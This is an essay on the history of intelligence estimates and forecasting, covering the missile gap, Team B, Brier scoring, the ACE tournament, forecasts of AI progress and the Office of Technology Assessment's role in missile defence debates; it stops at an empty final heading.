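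By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas. They had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, including two they had not suspected, and had learned that many suspected sites were not launch complexes. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate to 10 to 25 launchers and forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, when the true figure was 91. The Air Force still expected about 250.

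Correcting the estimates took almost four years from the first large one, and about 13 months from the first satellite film. Open debate probably could not have corrected them much faster, because outsiders could have usefully challenged the assumptions but could not have photographed the launch sites. Secrecy also made it harder for the Soviet Union to plan ways of fooling the satellites.

The correction quickly reached the public, again through a leak. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread alarm about the gap, reported that the Soviet Union had well under 50 missiles. In October the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were superior, but he didn't mention satellites. The government could evidently publish a result while protecting the data behind it, although Eisenhower had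 been unable to convince his critics without revealing the data.

### Team B

By the 1970s some critics thought the estimates were too low. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's base study, argued in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974) that the government had regularly underestimated Soviet missile deployments since the early 1960s. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens, proposed having outsiders compete with the government's analysts. William Colby, then director of the CIA, refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976.

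Team B consisted of three panels, which, according to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, covered the accuracy of Soviet missiles, Soviet air defences and Soviet strategic objectives. Each panel got the same classified data as the CIA's own analysts. Rival assessments of an AI model could also share data in this way. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, caused nearly all the controversy and is usually what people mean by "Team B".

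When Team B first met, on 18 August, Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report, joined as an adviser. General Keegan, who had looked for missiles in monasteries, briefed the panel.

Pipes's panel had at most twelve weeks. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), accused the official estimators of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Americans mostly saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimators assumed that Soviet leaders wanted missiles mainly to deter an attack. The panel believed that Soviet leaders sought superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It said the estimators relied too much on satellite photographs and too little on Soviet military writing.

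This was a fair warning about method, but mirror-imaging can also make estimates too high. In 1960, American analysts worked out how many missiles they would want if they were Soviet planners, and their answer was far too high.

### Checking Team B's forecasts

The panel's clearest forecast concerned the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber. The CIA thought it was mainly for use against Europe and China, while the panel stressed that it could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air. The Soviet Union had a little over 20 in service, and the panel expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984", which would have required building about 65 a year. According to Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of Team B, there were 235 in 1984, which works out to about 30 built a year. Production reached about 500 only in 1993.

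The panel's reasoning about submarines resembled Keegan's. The official estimate gave the Soviet Union little chance of learning to track American missile submarines in the open ocean within ten years. The panel found it hard to understand why a country spending so much on the problem had no new detection system in service, and suggested that it might already have some that nobody had noticed. The Soviet navy did fit some submarines with wake-detecting sensors, but no evidence has since shown that it could reliably find the American submarines. The panel's criticism was still partly right, because the official estimators had sounded surer than their evidence allowed.

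The panel was also right that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet military spending. The agency had recently doubled its figure, partly because of a source who had seen the 1970 budget. But analysts had already counted many of the weapons by satellite. If the same weapons cost twice as much, Soviet arms factories were less efficient and the burden on the economy was heavier than analysts had thought. The panel instead concluded that civilian needs would not limit Soviet strategic forces in the foreseeable future. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet weapons purchases had hardly grown since 1976.

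The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the historian Raymond Garthoff's view that virtually all of the team's criticisms "proved to be wrong". Garthoff had helped write estimates at the CIA, so he was not neutral, but the record on weapons mostly supports him. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had all overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces, so in 1976 Team B was trying to raise estimates that were already too high.

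### The argument about intentions

Defenders of Team B think its main achievement was making officials take Soviet doctrine seriously. Pipes's *Team B* (1986) links the exercise to the decline of the idea that American strategy could rest on mutual destruction alone. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) maintains that some faults the panel identified still distort American assessments. The Soviet Union did build hundreds of hardened command posts, and Warsaw Pact war plans that became public after the Cold War assumed heavy use of nuclear weapons in Europe.

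A military plan for nuclear war does not show that the country's leaders expected to win one. For *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet officers and officials and concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly the fear of nuclear war restrained Soviet leaders. Former officials may remember themselves as more peaceful than they were, but the interviews are better evidence than anyone had in 1976.

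The panel's theory was also very hard to refute, because almost any Soviet behaviour would have fitted it. It held that Soviet leaders acted boldly when the balance of power favoured them and, when it didn't, acted cautiously while waiting for a better chance. Paul Warnke, a former arms control official, thought it should have been obvious that outsiders could not usefully produce an independent analysis of Soviet objectives.

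Critics objected most to the choice of members. The panel openly stated that its members were "deliberately selected" from people with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Its task was to test whether a good case could be made for that view. That is a reasonable job for an advocate, but nobody appointed a panel to argue that the official estimates were too alarming.

The Senate Intelligence Committee accepted in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* that outside review was legitimate and that the panels had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. It thought the exercise was less useful than it could have been because the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

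The panel's conclusions helped opponents of arms control and supporters of a larger defence budget. The panel, in turn, suspected the official estimators of playing down threats to protect arms talks. Most people had no way to judge whether the panel or the official estimators were right. Newspapers reported the panel's conclusions in late 1976, but its report stayed secret until 1992, the year after the Soviet Union collapsed.

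People within the government could challenge the Team B report at once. In the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), an official considered whether to treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". Analysts could count Backfire bombers as they left the factory, so they could correct the Backfire forecast within a few years. The claims about Soviet intentions took until the 1990s to test, and satellites could not have sped that up much. A third panel with the opposite leaning would have exposed more of the assumptions in 1976, particularly if all the teams had given dated probabilities that somebody could later score.

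## Forecasting tournaments: testing intelligence forecasts by score

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what probability the forecaster had in mind. National Intelligence Estimates rarely gave one. An estimate from March 1951 said that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that reviewed the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the rest of the board. One member had meant about 20%, another about 80%, and the others something in between.

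### Words for odds

Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, tried to give such words fixed meanings. They began with 11 phrases and gave each a number, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each give or take 5 to 12 percentage points. They wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it.

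Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought this gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would take the words loosely, however carefully writers chose them. Kent admitted the second point. He gave up trying to get a fixed vocabulary adopted or the chart printed in the back of every estimate, but he kept nagging individual colleagues.

The phrase "serious possibility" remained ambiguous. In a survey that the CIA reports in *Def of Estimative Expressions*, analysts most often took it to mean 60% and policy officials 70%, but only about half of each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer. Such misunderstandings could do harm. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair" chance of success. General David Gray, who worked on their assessment, had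 meant about 30%. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), he was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

### How the Brier score works

Once forecasters give numbers, the usual way to score them is a formula that Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. For a question with two outcomes, the best score is 0 and the worst is 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

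Suppose a cautious forecaster gives each of ten events a 60% chance, while a confident one gives each of them 90%.

| | Score if an event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if 9 of 10 happen | Average if 6 of 10 happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (60%) | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Confident (90%) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Always says 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The confident forecaster does better if more than three quarters of the events happen. If only six happen, the confident forecaster does worse than someone who answers 50% every time.

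The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The first term is zero only when q equals p, so moving q away from p in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Nobody attacked Yugoslavia in 1951. The board member who had meant 20% would have scored 0.08, Kent would have scored about 0.85, and the member who had meant 80% would have scored 1.28. One event is little evidence of who had the best judgment, because a good forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. Telling skill from luck takes dozens of questions, and the forecasters have to answer the same ones, since anybody can get a good score on easy questions.

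### The ACE tournament

From 2011 to 2015 the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. Five university-based teams recruited forecasters and competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities for questions the agencies chose. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock had previously collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models.

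Most of the questions had a yes or no answer and a deadline. One was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers at any time. The Good Judgment Project began with 2,246 volunteers, who were not representative of the public, since all had a university degree and 83% were men. Each received $150 for the first year, regardless of how well they did.

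Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the experiments they ran in the first two years. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates when they had them. At the end of the first year, the project named the 60 best performers, about 2% of the total, superforecasters and put them in five teams of their own. The table gives the average Brier scores in the second year by when people made their forecasts.

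| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in its last week, when much of the uncertainty had usually gone. They also did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had reached the top by luck. But the project had selected them, praised them and grouped them with other good forecasters at the same time, so the table doesn't show how much of their accuracy came from skill and how much from the help they gave each other.

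In the first year, some people worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, much as in a Delphi study. They were more accurate than people who saw no one else's forecasts and less accurate than people who could argue in teams. This is better evidence that feedback helps than Dalkey's small experiments. The teams' results also go against his finding that discussion does harm, perhaps because these teams had months to look things up and were coached in how to disagree.

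Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues estimated in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that recruiting better forecasters, training and teamwork each improved accuracy by roughly 10%. Better ways of combining the forecasts added another 35% over a plain average. The project gave more weight to people with good records and then "extremized" the result, or pushed it away from 50%. For example, an average forecast of 70% means odds of 7 to 3. Squaring the odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. Extremizing makes sense when people hold different evidence that points the same way, because each would be more confident if they knew everything the group knows. If they all rely on the same evidence, extremizing makes the group overconfident.

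With all these methods together, the project's best forecasts beat the average of untrained people working alone by 60%. IARPA had hoped forecasts would beat the crowd's average by 20% in the first year and 50% by the fourth. Tetlock told Edge (2015) that the project passed the fourth-year target in the first year.

The results for training and teams are now less secure. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2025) analysed the same data with a model that estimates each person's underlying ability. Once it controlled for other variables, the effects of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed. Mellers and colleagues had assigned people at random, so the differences in accuracy between their groups are probably real. The re-analysis casts more doubt on the explanation for those differences. Teams may have helped people to answer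 more strategically without making them better judges of world events. This distinction matters more to an agency that wants to train its analysts than to one that only wants accurate forecasts.

### Did access to secrets help?

On 1 November 2013, the columnist David Ignatius wrote in The Washington Post's *More Chatter Than Needed* that the project's top forecasters had performed "about 30 percent better" than the average for intelligence analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". He attributed the figure to an unnamed participant in the project and gave no study or number of questions. Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015) repeated it as something Mellers had "heard". Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still applied the figure to superforecasters in a paper by Karvetski (2021).

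The only study known to support a number of this size is by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and three colleagues. They compared the volunteers with the intelligence agencies' own prediction market, which ran on a classified network. Analysts in this market used points instead of money to buy and sell shares in whether an event would happen. If a share will be worth 100 points if the event happens, a price of 30 points implies a chance of about 30%.

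Goldstein's team used 139 questions that both groups answered between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23, and the best of the project's methods scored 0.15, which is 34.7% better when calculated from the unrounded scores. Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, later pointed out that the winning method combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, so the study never tested superforecasters on their own. They also noted that it didn't compare individuals from the two groups. Fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, so he may have heard about early results or some other comparison, but the executives say they don't know which.

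In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb pointed out a bigger problem. The project weighted and extremized the volunteers' forecasts, while the analysts' forecasts were combined through a market with little trading. The project also ran a prediction market for volunteers, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Tetlock seems to have held a similar view. In a remark that AI Impacts quotes, he put the lead over the agencies' market at 25 or 30%, "about the margin" by which superforecasters beat the project's own market. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method after seeing the results, but this matters little because several other methods came within 2% of it.

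Most of the 34.7% gain may therefore come from a better method of combining forecasts, which the agencies could also have used. Comparing the two markets is more useful for judging the value of secret information, and the analysts had no clear advantage in that comparison.

This could mean that the secrets added almost nothing, or that they helped but something else held the analysts back. The analysts had other work to do, and they chose their own questions, so a specialist on East Africa may have been guessing at the price of the rouble for fun. Secrets can also mislead. Experiments by Travers and colleagues, cited by a commenter on Arb's review, found that people give information more weight when they believe it is secret.

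The choice of questions probably matters most. IARPA could only ask volunteers about things it was willing to mention in public and whose outcomes somebody could check afterwards. Newspapers cover elections and oil prices thoroughly, so an intercepted phone call may add little. Counting the Soviet Union's missile launchers in 1961 was different, because it depended on finding the launch sites. A satellite found them, and no amount of training, teamwork or extremizing would have. The tournament is therefore good evidence that access to secrets adds little to forecasts of public events a few months ahead, but very weak evidence about facts that a government or company is hiding.

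### Scoring the analysts' written reports

Most intelligence forecasts appear in written reports, which are harder to score. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and put matching questions to the agencies' prediction market. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability each forecast implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to what happened than these estimates.

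David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, doubted that this showed a fault in the reports. The five readers had given their own forecasts before they opened each report. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019), he found that the reports looked more accurate when the reader was a better forecaster, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. The readers were apparently filling in vague wording with their own opinions, as Kent's colleagues had done in 1951.

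The readers' own forecasts come closer to testing whether the reports helped. Mandel calculated that their average Brier score was 0.194 before reading and 0.150 afterwards, compared with 0.188 for the market. Stastny and Lehner, however, found that reading the reports did not make the readers more accurate on average. There were only five readers, too few to settle whether the reports helped.

Analysts with access to secrets can forecast well. Mandel and Alan Barnes scored more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence agency made between 2005 and 2011. About three quarters were right and the probabilities were well calibrated, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted in *Forecasting can be useful, but only if done well* (2014). But no volunteers answered the same questions, so the study can't show how much of the analysts' accuracy came from secret information.

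Few agencies keep such records. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, write that the American agencies don't systematically check their estimates. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, found that many people in the agencies resist scoring and prefer that colleagues review the reasoning. Review is useful, but many well-qualified people reviewed the 1950s missile estimates without noticing how inaccurate the estimates were.

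### Scored forecasts of AI progress

In 2020 Georgetown University started Foretell, a public forecasting tournament on technology and security. It was later renamed INFER and became part of RAND, where Helmer and Gordon had once asked panels for dates that nobody could check. INFER's questions have deadlines and written rules for deciding the answer.

AI suits this kind of forecasting because researchers publish test scores every few months. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict how well AI would do on several tests. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected the best system to get about 13% right by mid-2022, but it got 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that by the contest's second year machine learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters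 still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated.

A larger tournament gave the same result. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity, and also asked them shorter-term questions that could be scored. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group had given to results like those AI later achieved.

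| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 1.67 for the experts and 1.91 for the superforecasters, where 2 is the worst possible. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who missed those advances was likely to be wrong on every row, and the results shouldn't count as four separate mistakes.

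The superforecasters probably made larger errors partly because they started from how often something had happened before, a habit that had served them well in ACE. This works for elections and border clashes but fails when a field speeds up. Knowing the field helped more here than a good record of forecasting politics. Bolder forecasts of AI are not always better, though, since *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred.

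In 2025 the institute began a panel, LEAP, whose members answer new questions every few weeks or months. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, one of which had already been solved. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the question to 277 experts in August and September 2025.

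A forecast of 60% for something that happens scores a respectable 0.32. If the deadline is 2040, the score is the same whether the event happens in the first year or the last, so it doesn't show whether the experts expected progress at about the right speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which would show sooner who is falling behind.

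AI systems now compete as forecasters too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that they had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that professionals still beat the best bots in a spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, where ten professionals answered 99 questions. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) objected that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on some of its questions. Of the systems and people with enough answers to judge, 442 scored worse than that price and none reliably beat it, so a forecaster could have matched the leaders on those questions by copying the price.

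## The Office of Technology Assessment and the missile defence disputes

In August 1969, American senators had to decide whether to fund a defence against missiles that the Soviet Union might have in the mid-1970s. Forecasts of that threat could not be scored before the vote. Eminent scientists gave the senators opposite advice, and some of the disputed figures were secret. The project survived the critical vote by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Three years later, Congress voted to create its own staff of analysts, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

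### What Safeguard was for

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptors at them. In September 1967 the Johnson administration announced a light system, called Sentinel, to protect the whole country against a possible Chinese attack. People near Boston, Chicago and other cities objected when the Army started acquiring land for the sites. In March 1969 President Nixon regrouped essentially the same weapons under the name Safeguard, now mainly to protect the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their underground silos.

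In *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (1972), the Harvard scientist Paul Doty separated three questions that senators had to answer: whether Minuteman would become vulnerable, whether Safeguard could protect it, and whether Safeguard was worth the price and the political risk. Doty noticed that supporters argued mostly about the danger to Minuteman, while opponents argued mostly that Safeguard wouldn't remove it, so both sides could have been right. A senator could follow a long argument about how many missiles would survive an attack and still have little idea whether to buy Safeguard.

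### Five per cent or 25 per cent

The best-known disagreement was about how many Minuteman missiles would survive a surprise attack by the Soviet Union's large SS-9 missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, who had led RAND's bomber base study, calculated that such an attack could leave only 5% of them. George Rathjens, a former government weapons analyst, estimated that at least 25% would survive.

Doty pointed out that the calculation needs only high school mathematics. The Pentagon thought the Soviet Union might have 420 SS-9s by the mid-1970s, with three warheads each, or 1,260 warheads for 1,000 silos. Suppose that 80% of them work, an invented figure, and that a working warhead has a 95% chance of destroying its silo, as Wohlstetter assumed. If the attackers assign every warhead in advance, 740 silos have one warhead aimed at them and 260 have two. A silo with one survives with a probability of:

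1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.24

With two independent warheads, the probability is 0.24², or about 0.06. Overall, about 19% of the silos survive.

If the attackers can instead see which missiles have failed and quickly send others to the same targets, they can put one working warhead on every silo, and only 5% of the silos survive. This result also depends on the 95% chance that a working warhead destroys its silo, which depends on the warhead's power and accuracy and on how much blast the silo can withstand.

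| Can the attackers replace failures? | Chance that a working warhead destroys its silo | Silos that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No | 95% | 19% |
| Yes | 95% | 5% |
| Yes | 75% | 25% |

Replacing failed missiles in this way was called reprogramming. Wohlstetter told senators that the methods were well known, and Rathjens answered that he had no reason to believe either country used them. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised the Pentagon for more than a decade, thought it possible in principle but very hard to do reliably. In a letter printed in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), he explained that the attackers might have to compute hundreds of flight paths within seconds. American planners had considered reprogramming for Minuteman and rejected it.

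Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey replied to Garwin that reprogramming was not the real source of the difference. Wohlstetter had reached nearly the same result without it, by assuming that each SS-9 carried as many one-megaton warheads as intelligence estimates allowed. They complained that Wohlstetter's opponents had never addressed that calculation. The complaint is fair, but readers without a clearance had no good way to check how many such warheads an SS-9 could carry, and even people with clearances did not know what Soviet engineers would build in the next six years.

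The opponents had a stronger argument about Safeguard itself. Minuteman would not need defending if the Soviet Union had few accurate warheads, and a large number would overwhelm the defence. The Pentagon projected that the Soviet Union would add about 50 SS-9s a year. If each carried three warheads, a defence able to stop 150 warheads would offset only one year's production. Garwin compared Safeguard to selling a climber a 200-foot rope for a 300-foot descent. The system also depended on a few large, expensive radars that had been designed for the earlier system and that an attacker could destroy first.

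Hoeber and McGarvey objected that the United States could add to its defences too. That is true, but the question then is which side could expand more cheaply, and the radars made Safeguard an unpromising system to build on. A year after the vote, the Pentagon conceded that the threat might grow beyond what Safeguard could handle, and began work on smaller radars.

The Soviet Union built fewer than 300 SS-9s and never deployed any with independently aimed warheads. In 1972 it signed a treaty with the United States that strictly limited missile defences. The only Safeguard site the Army finished, in North Dakota, became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it. But accurate Soviet missiles with multiple warheads arrived later in the decade. Wohlstetter had therefore predicted the danger to the silos too early, and Rathjens had also told senators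 that it would come sometime in the 1970s. Neither man's percentage helped much in deciding about Safeguard.

### Advice that senators could not read

Officials made the dispute harder to judge by citing experts whose advice was confidential. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel collected several cases in *Advice and Dissent* (1974). When a senator asked which independent scientists had taken part in the review of Safeguard, the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, mentioned the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later, Panofsky testified that he had run into Packard at an airport and talked to him for about half an hour, and that he thought the decision unwise.

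In 1970 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told senators that a committee including opponents of Safeguard had reported that the equipment "will do the job" the department wanted. He would not show them the report. Two members of the committee, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote that the committee had taken no such position. The Pentagon released the report that July, after the two men had testified. The committee had concluded that a more cost-effective system for defending Minuteman was possible, and had not agreed on whether Safeguard would work against China.

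Secrecy also allowed the administration to choose which intelligence the public saw. Time's *Busload of Megatons* describes Nixon telling reporters that the pattern in which Soviet test warheads landed resembled the layout of Minuteman silos. Such information was normally secret, and he released it while trying to win support for Safeguard. The claim may have been accurate, but outsiders could not see any intelligence that contradicted it.

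Congress was partly to blame. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee had followed its usual practice and heard no witnesses against the administration's missile defence. When senators did hear both sides, Doty noted, their staff could not judge such a technical dispute, and members who had already taken a position tended to choose the witnesses. He suggested that committees hire small, balanced panels of scientists to question the witnesses and then write an assessment.

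### The 1971 inquiry

In November 1969 Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine his opponents' conduct in the debate. He was a member of the society, but his opponents were not, and they declined to take part. A committee of six spent about a year and a half on its report, which filled a whole issue of the society's journal in September 1971.

The committee mostly upheld Wohlstetter. It found errors in Rathjens's use of a graph and of published data, and criticised some of his assumptions as biased. It also criticised Panofsky, Jerome Wiesner (a former presidential science adviser) and the physicist Steven Weinberg. Some of the errors were real. For example, Rathjens admitted he had wrongly said that Wohlstetter assumed the Soviet Union could replace every failed missile. Wohlstetter had left out 15% of the failures.

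Five members of the society's council opposed publication because they thought the society should not act as a court when it had no agreed rules and no power to make anyone give evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), a hostile account from a group that had opposed Safeguard, adds that one of the six investigators had been a Pentagon official during the debate and had earlier lost a position because of Rathjens. Leslie Edie, the society's vice president, defended the principle of criticising non-members. He pointed out that astronomers had publicly criticised Immanuel Velikovsky's theories of the solar system, although Velikovsky didn't claim to be an astronomer.

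Edie was right about that, but the committee had also chosen a narrow subject. It spent 63 pages mainly on the survival calculations and less than two on whether defending Minuteman was necessary or sensible. There, it said that the administration appeared to have avoided "the basic issue in the analysis of defenses", which was how easily an enemy could counter them. The committee also held the two sides to different standards. It let Wohlstetter assume reprogramming without evidence that the Soviet Union could do it. But when opponents doubted that the Soviet Union could pin Minuteman down with nuclear explosions overhead, the committee told them to show that no reasonable version of the tactic would work.

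Philip Morse, the society's first president, protested that the report implied that people "with access to secret information must always be right" in their assumptions. Donald Rumsfeld, then an adviser to Nixon, congratulated the society on a "magnificent service". Doty found that, among people who knew the subject well, all the opponents of missile defence disliked the report and all but one of the supporters liked it. The inquiry may have made some witnesses more careful with their calculations, but it did not give Congress a way to get advice that both sides would trust.

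### Daddario's office

In 1967, before the Safeguard debate, Emilio Daddario, a Democratic congressman from Connecticut, introduced a bill for a board that would assess new technologies. Congress was also arguing about pesticides, pollution and a supersonic airliner, and it depended on the executive branch for technical advice on most of these subjects. The idea of OTA therefore had other origins, but the missile dispute gave members a good reason to want such an office.

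Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Congress wanted early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms. Earlier versions of the bill had put outsiders on the governing board, but the final version gave votes only to six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. Daddario, who had left Congress by then, became the first director.

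A study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, often with the support of the senior member from the other party. If the board approved it, OTA's staff recruited an advisory panel of perhaps 15 to 20 people, including specialists, company representatives and critics of the technology. The panel met a few times to comment on the plan and the drafts, but its members did not have to agree and did not sign the conclusions. The staff wrote the report, with help from contractors and workshops, and sent drafts to many outside reviewers. The board then decided whether to release the report. A large study commonly took one to two years.

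OTA set out options and their probable consequences, and left Congress to choose among them. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), for example, compared ways of protecting a new missile from the kind of attack that Wohlstetter had worried about. It found five that looked feasible, including small submarines, large aircraft and thousands of shelters among which the missiles could move. The method was the systems analysis of the bomber base study, but Wohlstetter's team had recommended a system to one client, the Air Force. OTA's clients disagreed about what the missile was for, so a single ranking would have hidden the political choice.

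OTA's analysts also used scenarios. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979) described four kinds of attack and included a fictional account of life in Charlottesville, Virginia, afterwards. Herman Kahn had estimated how long recovery would take, but the report stressed that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those that analysts could. Delphi surveys and war games never became a regular part of OTA's work, even though Joseph Coates, who had defended Delphi against Harold Sackman's attack, worked there in the 1970s. OTA brought its panels together in person and printed the members' names. Readers could see who had given advice, which a Delphi study deliberately hides, but a confident member could presumably sway the panel.

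### Carter's paper on space weapons

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), included space-based lasers and particle beams. OTA asked Ashton Carter, a physicist who had worked on its study of the MX missile and later became Secretary of Defense, to assess these weapons. He had access to classified information but wrote *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (1984) for publication.

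Such a weapon works best in the few minutes while a missile's engines are burning, because the missile is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But satellites circle the Earth, so most are out of range when an attack begins. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of the satellites are within range and that each can destroy 50 missiles before the engines stop. To stop 1,000 missiles, the defender needs 20 satellites in range and 200 in orbit. If the attacker builds missiles whose engines burn for half as long, each satellite can destroy only 25, and the defender needs 400 in orbit.

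Carter examined the main proposed weapons and how an attacker could respond to them. He concluded that the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote to guide public expectations or national policy. As in the Safeguard debate, much depended on whether the Soviet Union could counter a defence for less than it would cost the United States to build one.

The Pentagon said the paper contained serious technical errors and asked OTA to withdraw it. OTA's director, John Gibbons, had outside experts with defence experience review the paper and the complaints. The experts supported the paper, and OTA refused to withdraw it.

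Officials defending a secret programme can always say that critics would change their minds if they knew more. That reply was much weaker against Carter, who had seen secret material, and against reviewers who could judge the Pentagon's complaints. The public still had to take the reviewers' word for anything that depended on secrets, but little of Carter's argument did, because it rested mainly on orbits, beam physics and countermeasures that engineers had already discussed in public.

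### The 1988 report and its missing chapters

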